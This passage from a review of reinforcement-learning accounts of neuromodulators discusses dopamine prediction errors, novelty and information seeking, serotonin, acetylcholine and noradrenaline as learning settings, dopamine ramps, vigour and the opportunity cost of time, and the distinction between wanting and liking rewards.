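Tail dopamine does not meet the first two criteria for a reward error, and in Greenstreet's mice stimulating it did not make a place attractive. The variety of responses in the VTA is easier to explain with partial errors, since most neurons there respond to reward. Gershman and colleagues propose broadening the idea of prediction error to cover sensory and motor responses as well. Like a TD model with freely chosen states, this theory can be tested only if researchers specify its predictions in advance.

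The outer dorsal striatum is the least settled case. Dopamine there followed a partial reward prediction error in the wheel task, where movement hardly mattered, but it followed the predictability of movements in mice that were not working for reward. To settle it, researchers would need to vary a movement's reward and its predictability separately while recording the same dopamine axons.

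## Novelty, information and the other neuromodulators

Suppose one port gives a thirsty mouse water on 40 per cent of visits and another gives it on 80 per cent. A learner that always takes the option with the higher stored value may find water at the poorer port and keep returning there. It then never visits the better port, so it has no prediction errors from which to learn that port's value. Reward prediction errors therefore do not determine when an animal should explore. They also do not determine how much each error should change a prediction.

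Novelty, uncertainty and the value of information could each give an animal a reason to explore, and they are easy to confuse. Novelty is how unfamiliar something is. Uncertainty is how unsure the animal is about what will happen. A gambler who has used the same slot machine for years finds nothing novel in it but is still uncertain about the next payout. The value of information is how much the animal would give up to become less uncertain. Two people may be equally unsure about tomorrow's weather, but the forecast is worth more to the one planning a picnic.

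### Advance news of a reward

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, tested whether two monkeys valued information they could not use. On each trial, a monkey chose one of two coloured targets by looking at it. A few seconds later it received a big or a small drink of water with equal probability, whichever target it had chosen. One colour led to a cue whose shape revealed the size of the drink, and the other led to a cue whose shape gave no information about it.

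An ordinary TD learner would value the two targets equally. If the big drink is worth 1 and the small one 0, the uninformative cue is worth 0.5. The informative cue is worth 1 half the time and 0 the other half, which also averages 0.5. Yet one monkey chose the informative target about 80 per cent of the time, and the other chose it nearly always.

Knowing the size might have helped the monkeys prepare to drink, so the researchers added a later cue that always revealed it. The monkeys then had only a choice between learning the size immediately and learning it slightly later. They still chose to learn it immediately, and when the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched their choice of colour.

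The researchers also recorded 47 presumed dopamine neurons, selected partly because they signalled the value of water. When only one target was available, these neurons typically fired more for the informative target than for the uninformative one. The difference was larger in the monkey with the stronger preference for information. In the other monkey, it was larger in sessions when the monkey chose information more often (a correlation of 0.44). These responses can still be described as reward prediction errors if information counts as a reward. That claim needs a separate measure of how much the monkeys valued information, which their choices provide.

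It is less clear why the monkeys valued the information. Good news might please a monkey more than bad news disappoints it. Suppose the big and small drinks are equally likely and worth 1 and 0. If the cue for the big drink is worth 1.2 instead of 1, the informative target averages 0.6 and the uninformative one 0.5. Alternatively, the monkeys may have disliked being uncertain. This is possible even though macaques in other experiments chose a variable reward over a fixed one, because that choice changes which rewards the monkey can get, whereas choosing information changes only when it finds out.

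Another possibility is that animals take pleasure in looking forward to a reward, and good news is valuable because it starts this pleasure. In a 2020 brain-imaging study of people, *The value of what's to come*, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex during the wait tracked a model's estimate of this pleasure, separately from ordinary reward expectation. Midbrain activity tracked changes in the expected combined value of anticipation and reward.

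The 2024 review *To know or not to know?* reports that both people and monkeys want information more when they are more uncertain. This is consistent with curiosity about rewards, but such experiments don't show whether the same neurons respond to facts unrelated to reward.

### Bonuses for exploring

Kakade and Dayan (2002), in *Dopamine*, proposed that responses to new stimuli reflect a bonus, a fictitious reward that encourages exploration. A novelty bonus n adds to the real reward:

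δ = r + n + γV(next state) − V(state)

The novelty bonus shrinks as the stimulus becomes familiar. While it lasts, it works like any reward, so places that lead to novelty gain value and the animal seeks them out. If the bonus fades too slowly, the animal may keep returning to a new place that has no food.

A shaping bonus avoids this problem by adding to the value of a state instead of to the reward. If φ is the extra value of a state, the error becomes:

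δ = r + γV(next state) − V(state) + γφ(next state) − φ(state)

Without discounting, the learner gains φ when it enters the new state and loses it on leaving. This leaves the total over a trial unchanged, so the bonus affects what the animal tries early on but not which behaviour is best in the end. The table compares the two for an unrewarded stimulus, with a starting bonus of 1, a learning rate of 0.3 and γ = 1. The novelty bonus falls as one divided by the number of presentations.

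| Presentation | Novelty bonus: error at onset | Novelty bonus: error just after | Shaping bonus: error at onset | Shaping bonus: error just after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2nd | 0.50 | 0 | 0.70 | −0.70 |
| 3rd | 0.33 | 0 | 0.49 | −0.49 |
| 10th | 0.10 | 0 | 0.04 | −0.04 |

The shaping error fades because ordinary learning gives the state a negative value that cancels φ. When a cat heard a new tone, one of its dopamine neurons fired a burst and then dipped, much like the shaping pattern. But a novelty bonus that lasts two time steps can also produce a dip after some learning, and the recording did not show how the dip developed over the first few presentations.

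Uncertainty can produce the same sequence without any bonus. In an earlier experiment that Kakade and Dayan modelled, monkeys saw one of two doors open, only one of which had food behind it. Dopamine neurons fired briefly even when the door without food opened, then dipped. If the monkey briefly cannot tell which door is opening, and the food is worth 2, its expected reward is 1. Once it can tell, its expected reward rises to 2 or falls to 0.

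A novelty bonus also differs from salience. A familiar fire alarm is highly salient but gets no novelty bonus, and salience alone gives an animal no reason to seek something out. Perceived salience, which includes attention, fades with familiarity as a bonus does, so a shrinking dopamine response cannot distinguish the two, but choices can. In the 2008 study *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, people's choices best fitted a model in which new pictures started with higher values than familiar ones. The size of the bonus was related to activity in the ventral striatum.

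Novelty may also stand in for uncertainty, since an animal has had little chance to learn the value of something new. The 2024 modelling study *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* proposes that rapid dopamine responses to novelty signal to the basal ganglia how uncertain a stored value is. In simulations, a learner that used these responses explored efficiently. It has not yet been shown that animals use them this way.

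### New objects as possible threats

In *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017) found that new odours strongly excited dopamine axons in the tail of the striatum. Dopamine axons in the ventral striatum responded only after the odours had been paired with a reward. This counts against the idea that the classic reward neurons carry a novelty bonus.

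Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues (2022), in *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction*, let mice roam an arena containing a new object. All 26 mice initially approached it nose first, keeping their tails behind them, and then retreated. Some later relaxed and exposed their tails to the object, while others never did.

The researchers separated stimulus novelty (the mouse has never met the object) from contextual novelty (the object is somewhere unexpected). Nine mice that met a familiar object in an unexpected place were at first as cautious as nine others that met a new object but, unlike them, soon relaxed. Surprise therefore seems to trigger the cautious inspection, and unfamiliarity seems to delay the relaxed approach that can follow. As in the earlier experiment with new objects, mice without the dopamine neurons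 that supply the tail of the striatum relaxed sooner. Among 15 intact mice, those with larger dopamine responses in that region spent less time near the object.

Akiti and colleagues explained why the mice differed with a version of the shaping bonus that predicts threat instead of reward. The initial threat prediction for a new object depends on how physically striking the object is. As the mouse approaches repeatedly, the prediction first spreads to places near the object and then declines because nothing bad happens. If the prediction crosses a threshold while it is rising, the mouse stops approaching and cannot discover that the object is harmless. Two mice with slightly different initial predictions can therefore behave in opposite ways.

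The dopamine response during an approach did not predict the mouse's behaviour on that approach once the researchers controlled for the number of earlier approaches. This is more consistent with a signal that drives learning than with one that triggers retreat. However, a model in which the tail signals salience also reproduced the range of behaviour, so the experiment does not show that the signal is a threat prediction.

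The ventral striatum may respond to novelty. *Novelty Influences Dopamine Responses to Conditioned and Unconditioned Aversive Stimuli over Extended* (2025) reports that new neutral stimuli increased dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens core. They also changed the dopamine response to familiar cues, sometimes from a decrease to an increase.

### One chemical for each setting

A bonus directs a learner's exploration, but the learner still needs settings for how it learns and chooses. In 2002, Kenji Doya proposed that the brain controls these settings with neuromodulators, chemicals that a few small groups of neurons release widely. In his proposal, dopamine carries the error δ, serotonin sets the discount factor γ, noradrenaline (norepinephrine) sets β, which controls how random choices are, and acetylcholine sets the learning rate α.

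OIST's *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning* explains the trade-off in each setting. If a goal is about ten steps away, γ should be around 0.9, because a lower value makes the learner short-sighted and a much higher one makes prediction harder. If one option is worth 0.6 and another 0.4, a learner chooses the better one 55 per cent of the time with β at 1 and 88 per cent with β at 10. A learning rate of 0.1 averages over roughly the last ten outcomes, which works well in a stable world but is slow to adapt when the world changes.

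The noradrenaline part of the proposal has held up best. Serotonin affects waiting, but recordings suggest that it signals value instead of setting the discount factor γ. Acetylcholine affects learning, though in the striatum it seems to control when dopamine drives learning. The proposal's assignment of a separate role to each neuromodulator has not held up, because experiments have linked the learning rate to serotonin and dopamine as well as acetylcholine.

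### Serotonin

Most of the serotonin that reaches the forebrain comes from the dorsal raphe nucleus in the brainstem. Neurons there fire more while rats wait for a delayed reward, and several laboratories have found that stimulating them makes animals wait longer. Doya's proposal predicts this, but an animal would also wait longer if serotonin made its situation seem better.

Recordings support the idea that serotonin neurons signal value. *Serotonergic neurons signal reward and punishment on multiple timescales* (2015) reports that these neurons fired most for cues that predicted reward, less for neutral cues and least for cues that predicted punishment. A salience signal would be high for both reward and punishment, and a discount factor would not be expected to change with each cue.

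Harkin, Grossman and colleagues (2025), in *A prospective code for value in the serotonin system*, proposed that the firing of serotonin neurons roughly reflects a compressed version of value, V, plus a multiple of its rate of change, dV/dt. The code is "prospective" because the signal runs ahead of the current value. When a cue raises V and V stays high, serotonin neurons should fire a burst and then stay above their usual rate, whereas dopamine neurons that signal a TD error should fire a burst and then settle at or slightly below theirs.

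A follow-up study, *Extracting Value Coding Features from Individual Serotonin Neurons*, suggests that this describes the population better than it describes single cells. Of 37 neurons in mice, about half tracked value, while thirst explained the activity of about two fifths. On average, the neurons' value estimates took over a hundred trials to adjust, much longer than the mice's licking did. A reviewer objected that the researchers had inferred thirst from how much water the mice had drunk, which makes thirst hard to separate from reward history.

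Some researchers have instead proposed that serotonin opposes dopamine. In 2025 Daniel Cardozo Pinto, Robert Malenka and colleagues reported that rewards raised dopamine and lowered serotonin in the nucleus accumbens of mice. Using light to blunt either response alone impaired learning modestly, and blunting both impaired it severely. Reproducing both responses reinforced behaviour more strongly than reproducing either alone.

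A fall in serotonin at reward is hard to reconcile with serotonin neurons firing more when prospects are good, unless the neurons that supply the accumbens behave differently from the rest. Release seems to vary by region. Spring and Nautiyal (2024), in *Striatal Serotonin Release Signals Reward Value*, found that serotonin in the dorsomedial striatum reflected a reward's value. Stimulation studies also conflict. According to the 2017 review *An Update on the Role of Serotonin and its Interplay with Dopamine*, activating serotonin neurons was rewarding in some experiments but not in others that used different genetic markers to target the cells. Some of the earlier experiments may also have activated neurons that release glutamate.

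Serotonin also affects the learning rate, which Doya proposed was controlled by acetylcholine. In *An effect of serotonergic stimulation on learning rates for rewards apparent after long intertrial intervals* (2018), mice learned faster from the outcomes of their choices when their serotonin neurons were stimulated. The effect appeared after long gaps between trials.

### Acetylcholine

In the cortex, acetylcholine helps animals learn from new sensory inputs, as would be expected if it signalled the learning rate. In the striatum, most acetylcholine comes from local neurons that fire steadily and pause around important events. *Dopamine and Acetylcholine in the Striatum* (Dinckol, Wenger and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that these neurons can make nearby dopamine axons release dopamine, which in turn restrains the neurons. The two signals are only loosely coupled, since disrupting dopamine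 signalling in the dorsomedial striatum shrinks the pauses without abolishing them, and the timing of the signals varies with the region and with what the animal is doing.

The timing of dopamine signals relative to changes in acetylcholine may determine what dopamine does. *Acetylcholine demixes heterogeneous dopamine signals for learning and moving* (Jang, McMahon Ward and Golden, 2026) reports that when dopamine rose after a dip in acetylcholine, it predicted the animal's behaviour and the firing of dorsomedial striatal neurons on later trials. When dopamine rose before the dip, it had no detectable relationship with learning. When it coincided with a burst of acetylcholine, it predicted how vigorously the animal turned.

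This agrees with the idea that a pause in acetylcholine marks which dopamine bursts lead to learning. It could also explain how one dopamine signal serves both learning and movement. In Doya's terms, acetylcholine would switch α between zero and a positive value from moment to moment, though in his model α adjusts gradually to suit the environment. But the relationships in Jang's recordings are correlations, so the next step is to shift the acetylcholine dips and see whether learning changes.

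### Noradrenaline

Noradrenaline neurons in the locus coeruleus, a small nucleus in the brainstem, can fire in brief bursts or at a raised steady rate. In an influential account, the bursts help an animal exploit the best option and the raised steady rate promotes exploration. Noradrenaline would then raise or lower β depending on the firing pattern.

Competitive games test this well because a predictable player loses. In *Frontal noradrenergic and cholinergic transients exhibit distinct spatiotemporal dynamics during competitive decision-making*, Wang, Ortega and colleagues (2025) studied mice playing matching pennies. A mouse wins water if it picks the same side as a computer that looks for patterns in its choices. Triggering noradrenaline release in the premotor cortex made mice more likely to explore the other side, but triggering acetylcholine release did not. This is the most direct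 support for any part of Doya's scheme.

Aloor, Sit and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural and neural mechanisms for stochastic choices in mixed strategy games*, also trained mice against a computer that exploited regularities in their choices and rewards, and the mice learned to be unpredictable. According to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Keeping your opponent guessing*, which describes this study and a companion one, the cortex still signalled reward when a choice was unpredictable, but the signal was no longer related to the next choice. Dopamine followed the outcomes, while noradrenaline reflected information over longer periods. Noradrenaline may therefore help to set an overall strategy as well as the randomness of single choices.

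In 2005 Angela Yu and Peter Dayan proposed a different role for noradrenaline, as a signal of surprise. In their theory, acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty and noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty. If a port gives water on 75 per cent of visits, a single dry visit reflects expected uncertainty. Five dry visits in a row would be about a one in a thousand chance, so the port has probably changed, and the mouse should revise its beliefs quickly. Noradrenaline would then raise the learning rate as well as encourage exploration.

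Cook, Swart and colleagues (2019), in *Catecholaminergic modulation of meta-learning*, gave people methylphenidate, a drug that slows the removal of both noradrenaline and dopamine. Compared with a placebo, it increased the difference between people's learning rates in changeable and stable periods, as Yu and Dayan's theory might predict. But because the drug affects both chemicals, we cannot tell from this result which one was responsible. Dopamine is a plausible candidate, given the evidence from mice that it sets the learning rate.

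## Value, effort and the speed of action

Doya's scheme covers how an animal learns and which option it chooses, but not how fast or how hard it works. Dopamine affects speed and effort too. People with Parkinson's disease move slowly, and amphetamine, which raises dopamine, makes animals more active. A reward prediction error seems a poor explanation for these effects, because it is zero whenever events match expectations, even if the animal expects a large reward. Value would explain them better, since an animal that expects a large reward soon has reason to hurry. Some researchers have therefore proposed that dopamine in the striatum signals value itself.

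### Dopamine that climbs towards a reward

The proposal rests largely on ramps, which are steady rises in dopamine over several seconds as an animal nears a reward. In *Prolonged dopamine signalling in striatum signals proximity and value of distant rewards* (2013), Howe, Tierney and colleagues used voltammetry to measure dopamine in nine rats that ran mazes for chocolate milk. Dopamine rose from the start of the run to the goal in 75 per cent of sessions in the lower striatum and 42 per cent in the outer dorsal striatum.

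The peak was almost the same on short and long runs, so the ramp did not track elapsed time. It did not depend on running speed either, and when a rat paused, dopamine stayed level or dipped slightly. Ramps were higher on the way to the end of the maze with more milk, even when both routes had the same length and turns. After the researchers swapped the amounts, the higher ramps switched to the other route, sometimes within a few trials.

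The errors of a fully trained TD learner should not ramp up like this. In the earlier example with three states, the learned values rose from 0.81 to 0.9 to 1 as the reward approached, but the error at each step was 0 because the discounted value of the next state matched the value of the current one. The ramps in the maze look like the values, not the errors.

In 2016 Berke's laboratory tested whether dopamine tracks value or prediction error more closely. Rats started each trial by poking their noses into a lit port, then chose left or right. The chance of a sugar pellet for each choice changed without warning. In all six rats, dopamine in the accumbens correlated more strongly with the value that a TD model assigned to each moment than with the model's prediction error. The group proposed that dopamine signals value continuously and that sudden jumps in value serve as prediction errors,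 so the same signal supports both motivation and learning.

If so, the neurons' firing should also reflect value. Mohebi and colleagues, from the same laboratory, recorded 27 tagged VTA neurons in this task and measured dopamine release with dLight. Cues raised both firing and release. On trials when a rat took more than two seconds to start, release also rose just before the rat poked the port, in all ten recording sessions, but firing did not. They concluded that bursts of firing promote learning, while local control of release in the accumbens drives motivation. They could not rule out value-like firing in some group of dopamine neurons they had missed.

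### The slope of value

A ramp in dopamine can also be a TD error signal. When γ is close to 1, the TD error before a reward is roughly the slope of the value curve, so it climbs if the curve gets steeper quickly enough. If value doubles at each step, from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and γ is 0.9, the errors are 0.08, 0.16 and 0.32.

Kim, Malik and colleagues (2019), in *A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales*, separated value from its slope by moving mice through a virtual corridor with water at the end. The scene moved at a set speed regardless of what the mouse did, but on some trials it jumped forward or stopped. The researchers recorded calcium in dopamine axons in the ventral striatum.

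| Test | If dopamine signals value | If dopamine signals the error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump to the same place from far away or from nearby | Step up to the same level | Brief burst, larger for the longer jump | Bursts 2.25 and 1.35 times the ramp's usual peak |
| Scene stops for five seconds | Stays level | Falls to baseline | Fell to baseline |
| Scene moves at double or half speed | Same peak | Higher or lower ramp | Higher or lower ramp |

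Jumps of equal length evoked larger bursts nearer the goal, so the value curve got steeper toward the goal, as the error account requires. The bursts also grew with the size of the reward, and mice that had not learned the task did not respond to the jumps, so surprise at the changing picture cannot explain the bursts. The pause is weaker evidence, because a mouse might decide the trial is over, and then value would fall too.

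The same experiments produced ramps in both dopamine release and firing. Nineteen tagged VTA neurons fired on average 1.89 more spikes per second at the peak of the ramp. This change is small, but calcium lingers for seconds after each spike, so the calcium signal exaggerates slow rises and understates brief bursts. Kim and colleagues argue that, after accounting for the sensor's slowness, the spikes Mohebi recorded would explain the release Mohebi measured over seconds, leaving a mismatch only over minutes. *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal phasic and ramping reward prediction error*, a 2022 study, also found ramps in VTA neurons as animals navigated to a goal. The ramps developed with learning and preceded better performance on the next trial, which favours interpreting them as an error signal that drives learning.

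The jump experiments are the best evidence on what dopamine ramps represent, and they favour prediction error over value. But they do not settle what the ramps in Howe's rats represent, because neither speed nor pauses had the effect there that Kim and colleagues found. One difference is that Howe's rats chose their own speed, so a rat that ran fast may have expected its reward sooner from the start. Nobody has run the jump test on an animal that controls its own approach in a real maze. Some researchers still defend the value reading, including de Jong, Liang and Lammel (2025) in *Dopamine ramps encode discounted future value on a moment-by-moment basis*.

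### Why the error does not vanish

The prediction-error interpretation also has a problem, because learning should eliminate the errors. A positive error at any step should raise the value of the preceding state, until the value curve is no steeper than discounting makes it and the errors are zero. If the signal does reflect prediction errors, something must prevent them from disappearing.

Forgetting would do so. Suppose each stored value loses 2 per cent of itself per trial and the learning rate is 0.2. The value stops changing when learning replaces what the animal forgets:

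0.2 × δ = 0.02 × V, which gives δ = 0.1 × V

The error then stays at a tenth of the value, so it rises as the value rises. A distorted representation of the states on the way to the reward could also make the errors persist. Mohebi and colleagues argue against this explanation because ramps grew over a few successive rewards while the error-like responses to cues shrank. They also argue that a signal carrying only errors could not explain dopamine's well-established link with motivation.

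Dopamine ramps may also reflect uncertainty. Lloyd and Dayan (2015), in *Tamping Ramping*, suggested that an animal may not know exactly when it will act, and that dopamine rises as this becomes clear. Mice that had to judge for themselves how long to wait before licking did lick earlier on trials when dopamine rose more steeply. Kim and colleagues instead point to uncertainty about how far away the reward is. In a corridor, the scenery constantly shows a mouse its distance from the water, but when it simply waits after an odour, its estimate of the time left becomes vaguer, which would flatten the value curve near the reward. Consistent with this, dopamine also ramped when a bar moved down a screen towards a point at which water arrived.

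Floeder and colleagues played mice an eight-second tone and gave them sucrose one second later. The tone either kept the same pitch or changed pitch steadily, and the average gap between trials was either 8 or 55 seconds. Dopamine ramped only when the pitch changed and the gap was short, so a changing cue was not enough on its own. The ramps appeared on the first day of that condition and disappeared on the first day after it. Mice in a virtual corridor also showed ramps with short gaps but not with long ones.

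ANCCR, the theory of retrospective learning that motivated the experiment, attributes this to the length of the eligibility trace. In the simulations, the trace's time constant was a fifth of the average time between rewards, or 3.4 seconds with short gaps and 12.8 seconds with long ones. With the shorter time constant, a sound one second before the reward has a trace of 0.75 when the reward arrives, and a sound eight seconds before it has a trace of only 0.10. With the longer one, the traces are 0.92 and 0.54. So when rewards come often, the last sounds get most of the credit and dopamine climbs.

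Other theories can fit the results, but only with extra assumptions. The theory that dopamine signals value requires mice to discount delays more steeply when gaps are short. An explanation based on prediction errors with many discount factors requires the opposite. The researchers acknowledge that they did not design the experiment to choose between theories. Their strongest evidence against the value theory may be that mice licked about as much before the reward, and ran about as fast, with ramps as without them. If ramps drove effort, one would expect a difference.

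### A fast learner and a slow one

Luke Priestley and Thomas Akam of Oxford offer a different reason for persistent errors in *Dopamine ramps as a normative consequence of dual-process control* (2026). Like the network that Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton built, their model combines a slow learner in the basal ganglia with a fast one, probably in the frontal cortex, that uses a world model. The fast learner's values help to set the target for learning but not the prediction that the target corrects:

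δ = r + γ[k × V_fast(next state) + (1 − k) × V_slow(next state)] − V_slow(state)

The simulations used a weight k of 0.5. Early in training, V_slow is close to 0 everywhere while V_fast is already correct. With γ at 0.9, moving into a distant state worth 0.4 gives an error of 0.18, and moving into a state worth 1 beside the goal gives 0.45, so the error ramps up toward the goal. These errors train the slow learner sooner than its own predictions would, and they are zero once the slow values are correct.

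According to *A new dual-process theory solves the mystery of dopamine ramps* (Petrova, 2026), the model also reproduces Kim's results for jumps and changes of speed, and explains why changing the reward at a goal alters the ramp on the next approach, even by another route. A slow learner would have to update each route separately.

Three eLife reviewers liked the idea but noted that ordinary TD learning with a steep value curve already fits Kim's results. One also asked why, on this theory, ramps are common in navigation but rare when an animal waits after a cue. Another objected that dopamine neurons add and subtract versions of the same signal in the circuit described in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, so an extra input that only adds would bias the error upwards and teach the slow learner values that are too high.

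The theory's clearest prediction is that ramps fade with long training, but the evidence conflicts. *Dynamic mesolimbic dopamine signaling during action sequence learning and expectation violation* (2016) reports that dopamine rose while rats performed a learned series of actions, and that the rise disappeared with overtraining. The rise returned when the reward was unexpectedly large, but not when only its taste changed. The ramps in Howe's rats did not shrink as the animals improved over 15 to 35 days of training, with about 40 trials a session. The slow learner in the simulations had a learning rate of 0.01, which should close most of the gap within several hundred trials. A lower rate would reconcile the theory with Howe's data, but would make the prediction harder to test.

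*Anticipation of Appetitive Operant Action Induces Sustained Dopamine Release* (2023) also found a dopamine ramp that remained stable over 14 days. The ramp appeared in rats that had to act for their reward but not in rats that received it regardless, although in both groups the cue stayed constant and the food came no closer during it. This supports a link between ramps and action that changing scenery and fast learning don't obviously explain, so ramps may have more than one cause.

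### The cost of time

*Tonic dopamine* (Niv, Daw and colleagues, 2006) proposed another way for dopamine to affect motivation before anyone had described dopamine ramps in mazes. Most reinforcement learning models describe how an agent chooses which action to take. The paper's model also describes how the agent chooses the speed of the action, called vigour.

Acting fast is tiring, and acting slowly wastes time that the animal could have spent earning other rewards. This second cost is the opportunity cost of time. Let τ be the time an action takes, C a constant for how costly it is to hurry, and R the average reward the animal earns per second. In the simplest version:

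total cost = C/τ + Rτ

The cost is lowest where its slope, −C/τ² + R, equals zero, so the best time is

τ = √(C/R)

With C at 4, the costs are as follows.

| Time taken | Total cost when R = 1 | Total cost when R = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 8.5 | 10 |
| 1 second | 5 | 8 |
| 2 seconds | 4 | 10 |
| 4 seconds | 5 | 17 |

Quadrupling the reward rate halves the best time to spend on an action, from two seconds to one. The reward for the action itself does not appear in the formula, so a high reward rate should speed up everything the animal does. A hungry rat should even work faster for water, because it can then get back to working for food sooner.

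Niv and colleagues suggested that tonic dopamine, probably in the nucleus accumbens, represents the average reward rate, R. This would explain why drugs that raise dopamine speed animals up and why losing dopamine slows them down, without giving the phasic error signal a second function.

### Does tonic dopamine follow the reward rate?

Berke's 2016 experiment supports part of this idea. In microdialysis samples taken every minute, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens followed the recent reward rate more closely than any of 18 other substances did, though the correlation accounted for only 15 per cent of the variation. Dopamine was also weakly linked to the number of trials the rats attempted, but that link disappeared once the researchers accounted for reward rate, so dopamine was not simply following activity.

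Mohebi and colleagues' results support Berke's argument that such slow correlations are averages of fast changes. When they measured dopamine release on a fast timescale, it tracked moment-to-moment value better than it tracked the reward rate in every session, and the steady firing of VTA dopamine neurons did not follow the reward rate. The slow correlation also held only in some places, including the accumbens core and one part of the prefrontal cortex, but not in the accumbens shell or the dorsomedial striatum. The theory could still be right if cells that receive dopamine average it over time, a possibility that Mohebi and colleagues leave open.

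The reward rate may also affect phasic dopamine. *Reward-reset interval timing drives patch foraging decisions through neural state transitions* (2025) reports that rewards evoked larger dopamine responses in the dorsomedial striatum when the overall reward rate was low. A learner that subtracts the average rate from each reward would show this:

δ = r − R + V(next state) − V(state)

If value does not change, a reward of 1 in a one-second step gives a prediction error of 0.8 when the average reward rate, R, is 0.2 per second, and 0.5 when R is 0.5. In this model, a high reward rate therefore makes dopamine bursts smaller, whereas in the theory of vigour it raises the background level of dopamine.

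### Dopamine and effort

Dopamine can influence the decision to work. In Berke's 2016 experiment, stimulating dopamine release for half a second when the start port lit up made rats that were not already waiting there begin sooner, after a median of 2.16 seconds instead of 2.64. The researchers chose pulses that released about as much dopamine as an unexpected reward. The stimulation did not make the rats move to the port any faster once they had set off. Stimulation after a choice had a teaching effect, making the rats more likely to repeat that choice, but it did not make them start the next trial sooner.

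Rats that have lost dopamine in the accumbens still seek food, but they avoid tasks that demand many responses and choose an easier way to get it. The formula for vigour does not explain this avoidance well. At the best speed, the total cost of an action is 2√(CR), so a rat that underestimates R should work more slowly but find demanding tasks less costly. If losing dopamine instead raised C, the cost of hurrying, the rat would slow down and avoid hard work.

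*Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016) describes two tasks in which healthy volunteers weighed effort against reward. As the title states, changing dopamine altered vigour independently of the opportunity cost of their time. This fits an effect of dopamine on C better than one on R.

Drug studies are hard to combine because a low dose of a drug that blocks dopamine receptors can raise dopamine by acting on receptors that limit its release. For this kind of reason, the meta-analysis *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans* reversed the expected direction of effect for low doses. It treated vigour, reward learning and the discounting of delayed rewards as separate outcomes, and concluded that dopamine and serotonin alter specific processes.

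The opportunity-cost idea still explains choices about delay well. If dopamine signals the value of time, blocking it should make people more willing to wait. *Toward a Unifying Account of Dopamine's Role in Cost-Benefit Decision Making* (2022) reports that drugs that block D2 receptors do have this effect. But they also make people more willing to accept risk, which the value of time does not explain. The review proposes instead that higher tonic dopamine favours whatever reward seems closest, either because it comes sooner or because it is more certain.

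## Wanting, liking and reward cues

Rats that avoid hard work for food after losing dopamine might enjoy food less, or enjoy it just as much but want it less. In the 1980s, the dominant view was that dopamine produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, came to think that dopamine makes animals pursue rewards without making the rewards more pleasant.

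"Liking", or hedonic impact, is the pleasure of receiving a reward. "Wanting", or incentive salience, is the power of a reward or its cue to attract an animal and motivate pursuit. According to *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, a cue has this power if the animal approaches it, will work to obtain the cue alone, and pursues the reward harder when the cue appears.

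Learning is separate from both wanting and liking. Someone who has just eaten a large meal still knows that the smell of a bakery means cake, but the smell no longer makes them want any.

The quotation marks also distinguish "wanting" from conscious desire. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes people who used cocaine and could press one button for a very low dose or another for salt water. They said that both buttons gave only salt water, yet they pressed the cocaine button more often. The dose may have had a faint effect that did not show up in their reports, but they did not knowingly choose cocaine.

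### Pleasure without dopamine

Berridge measured "liking" in rats from their facial reactions. Rats, monkeys and human babies lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. Drugs that block dopamine receptors did not reduce the reactions to sweetness, which they should have done if dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge's group then used a toxin to remove 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the accumbens and dorsal striatum. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord, but they reacted normally when the researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste, and then gaped at it.

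Facial reactions to taste are an uncertain measure of pleasure. *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* notes that rats with the forebrain disconnected from the brainstem, and babies born without most of the forebrain, show the same reactions to sweetness. So a brainstem reflex could produce the reactions without any feeling. In intact rats they are more than a fixed reflex, because learned aversions and a lack of salt change the reaction to the same taste. The reactions probably show how the brain evaluates a taste, which may not match how the taste feels.

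People can report how much they like a reward. Parkinson's patients, who have lost much of their dopamine, gave sugar and milkshakes normal ratings for pleasantness, even when they were apathetic about such rewards. Lowering dopamine in other people reduced how much they wanted rewards, including drugs, but not how much they liked them. Music may be an exception. In 2019 Laura Ferreri and colleagues found that people enjoyed music more after taking a drug that raises dopamine and less after taking one that blocks dopamine receptors.

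Peciña and colleagues (2003), in *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards*, studied mutant mice with 70 per cent more dopamine outside their cells than ordinary mice. In a runway with a sweet reward at the end, the mutants set off sooner, paused less and resisted distractions better. They did not show stronger signs of "liking" sucrose. But they also learned the runway in fewer trials, so faster learning could explain some of their eagerness, and their brains may have adapted to a lifetime of extra dopamine.

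Also in 2003, Cannon and Palmiter reported that mice unable to make dopamine still preferred sugar water to plain water. This fits the idea that sugar remains pleasant without dopamine, but it also suggests that animals can choose between rewards without dopamine, which is harder to explain if "wanting" depends on it. According to *Morphine reward in dopamine deficient mice*, such mice also came to prefer a place where they had received morphine if they were given caffeine or a dopamine precursor during the test. Caffeine does not replace the missing dopamine, so it may have made the mice active enough to show their preference.

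Opioids, which include morphine and similar chemicals made by the brain, seem to matter more for pleasure than dopamine does. *'Liking' and 'wanting' food rewards* (Berridge, 2009) describes "hedonic hotspots" of about a cubic millimetre in the accumbens and in the ventral pallidum, one of its main targets. Opioid drugs injected into these sites make rats react more positively to sweetness. Peciña and Berridge found in 2005 that injections elsewhere in the same part of the accumbens made rats eat more without making their reactions more positive. Injected drugs spread through tissue, so the borders of the hotspots are approximate, and the evidence again depends on facial reactions.

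### Stimulation that animals cannot leave alone

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to receive electrical stimulation through an electrode in the brain. Some rats pressed for hours, and many researchers concluded that the stimulation was intensely pleasant.

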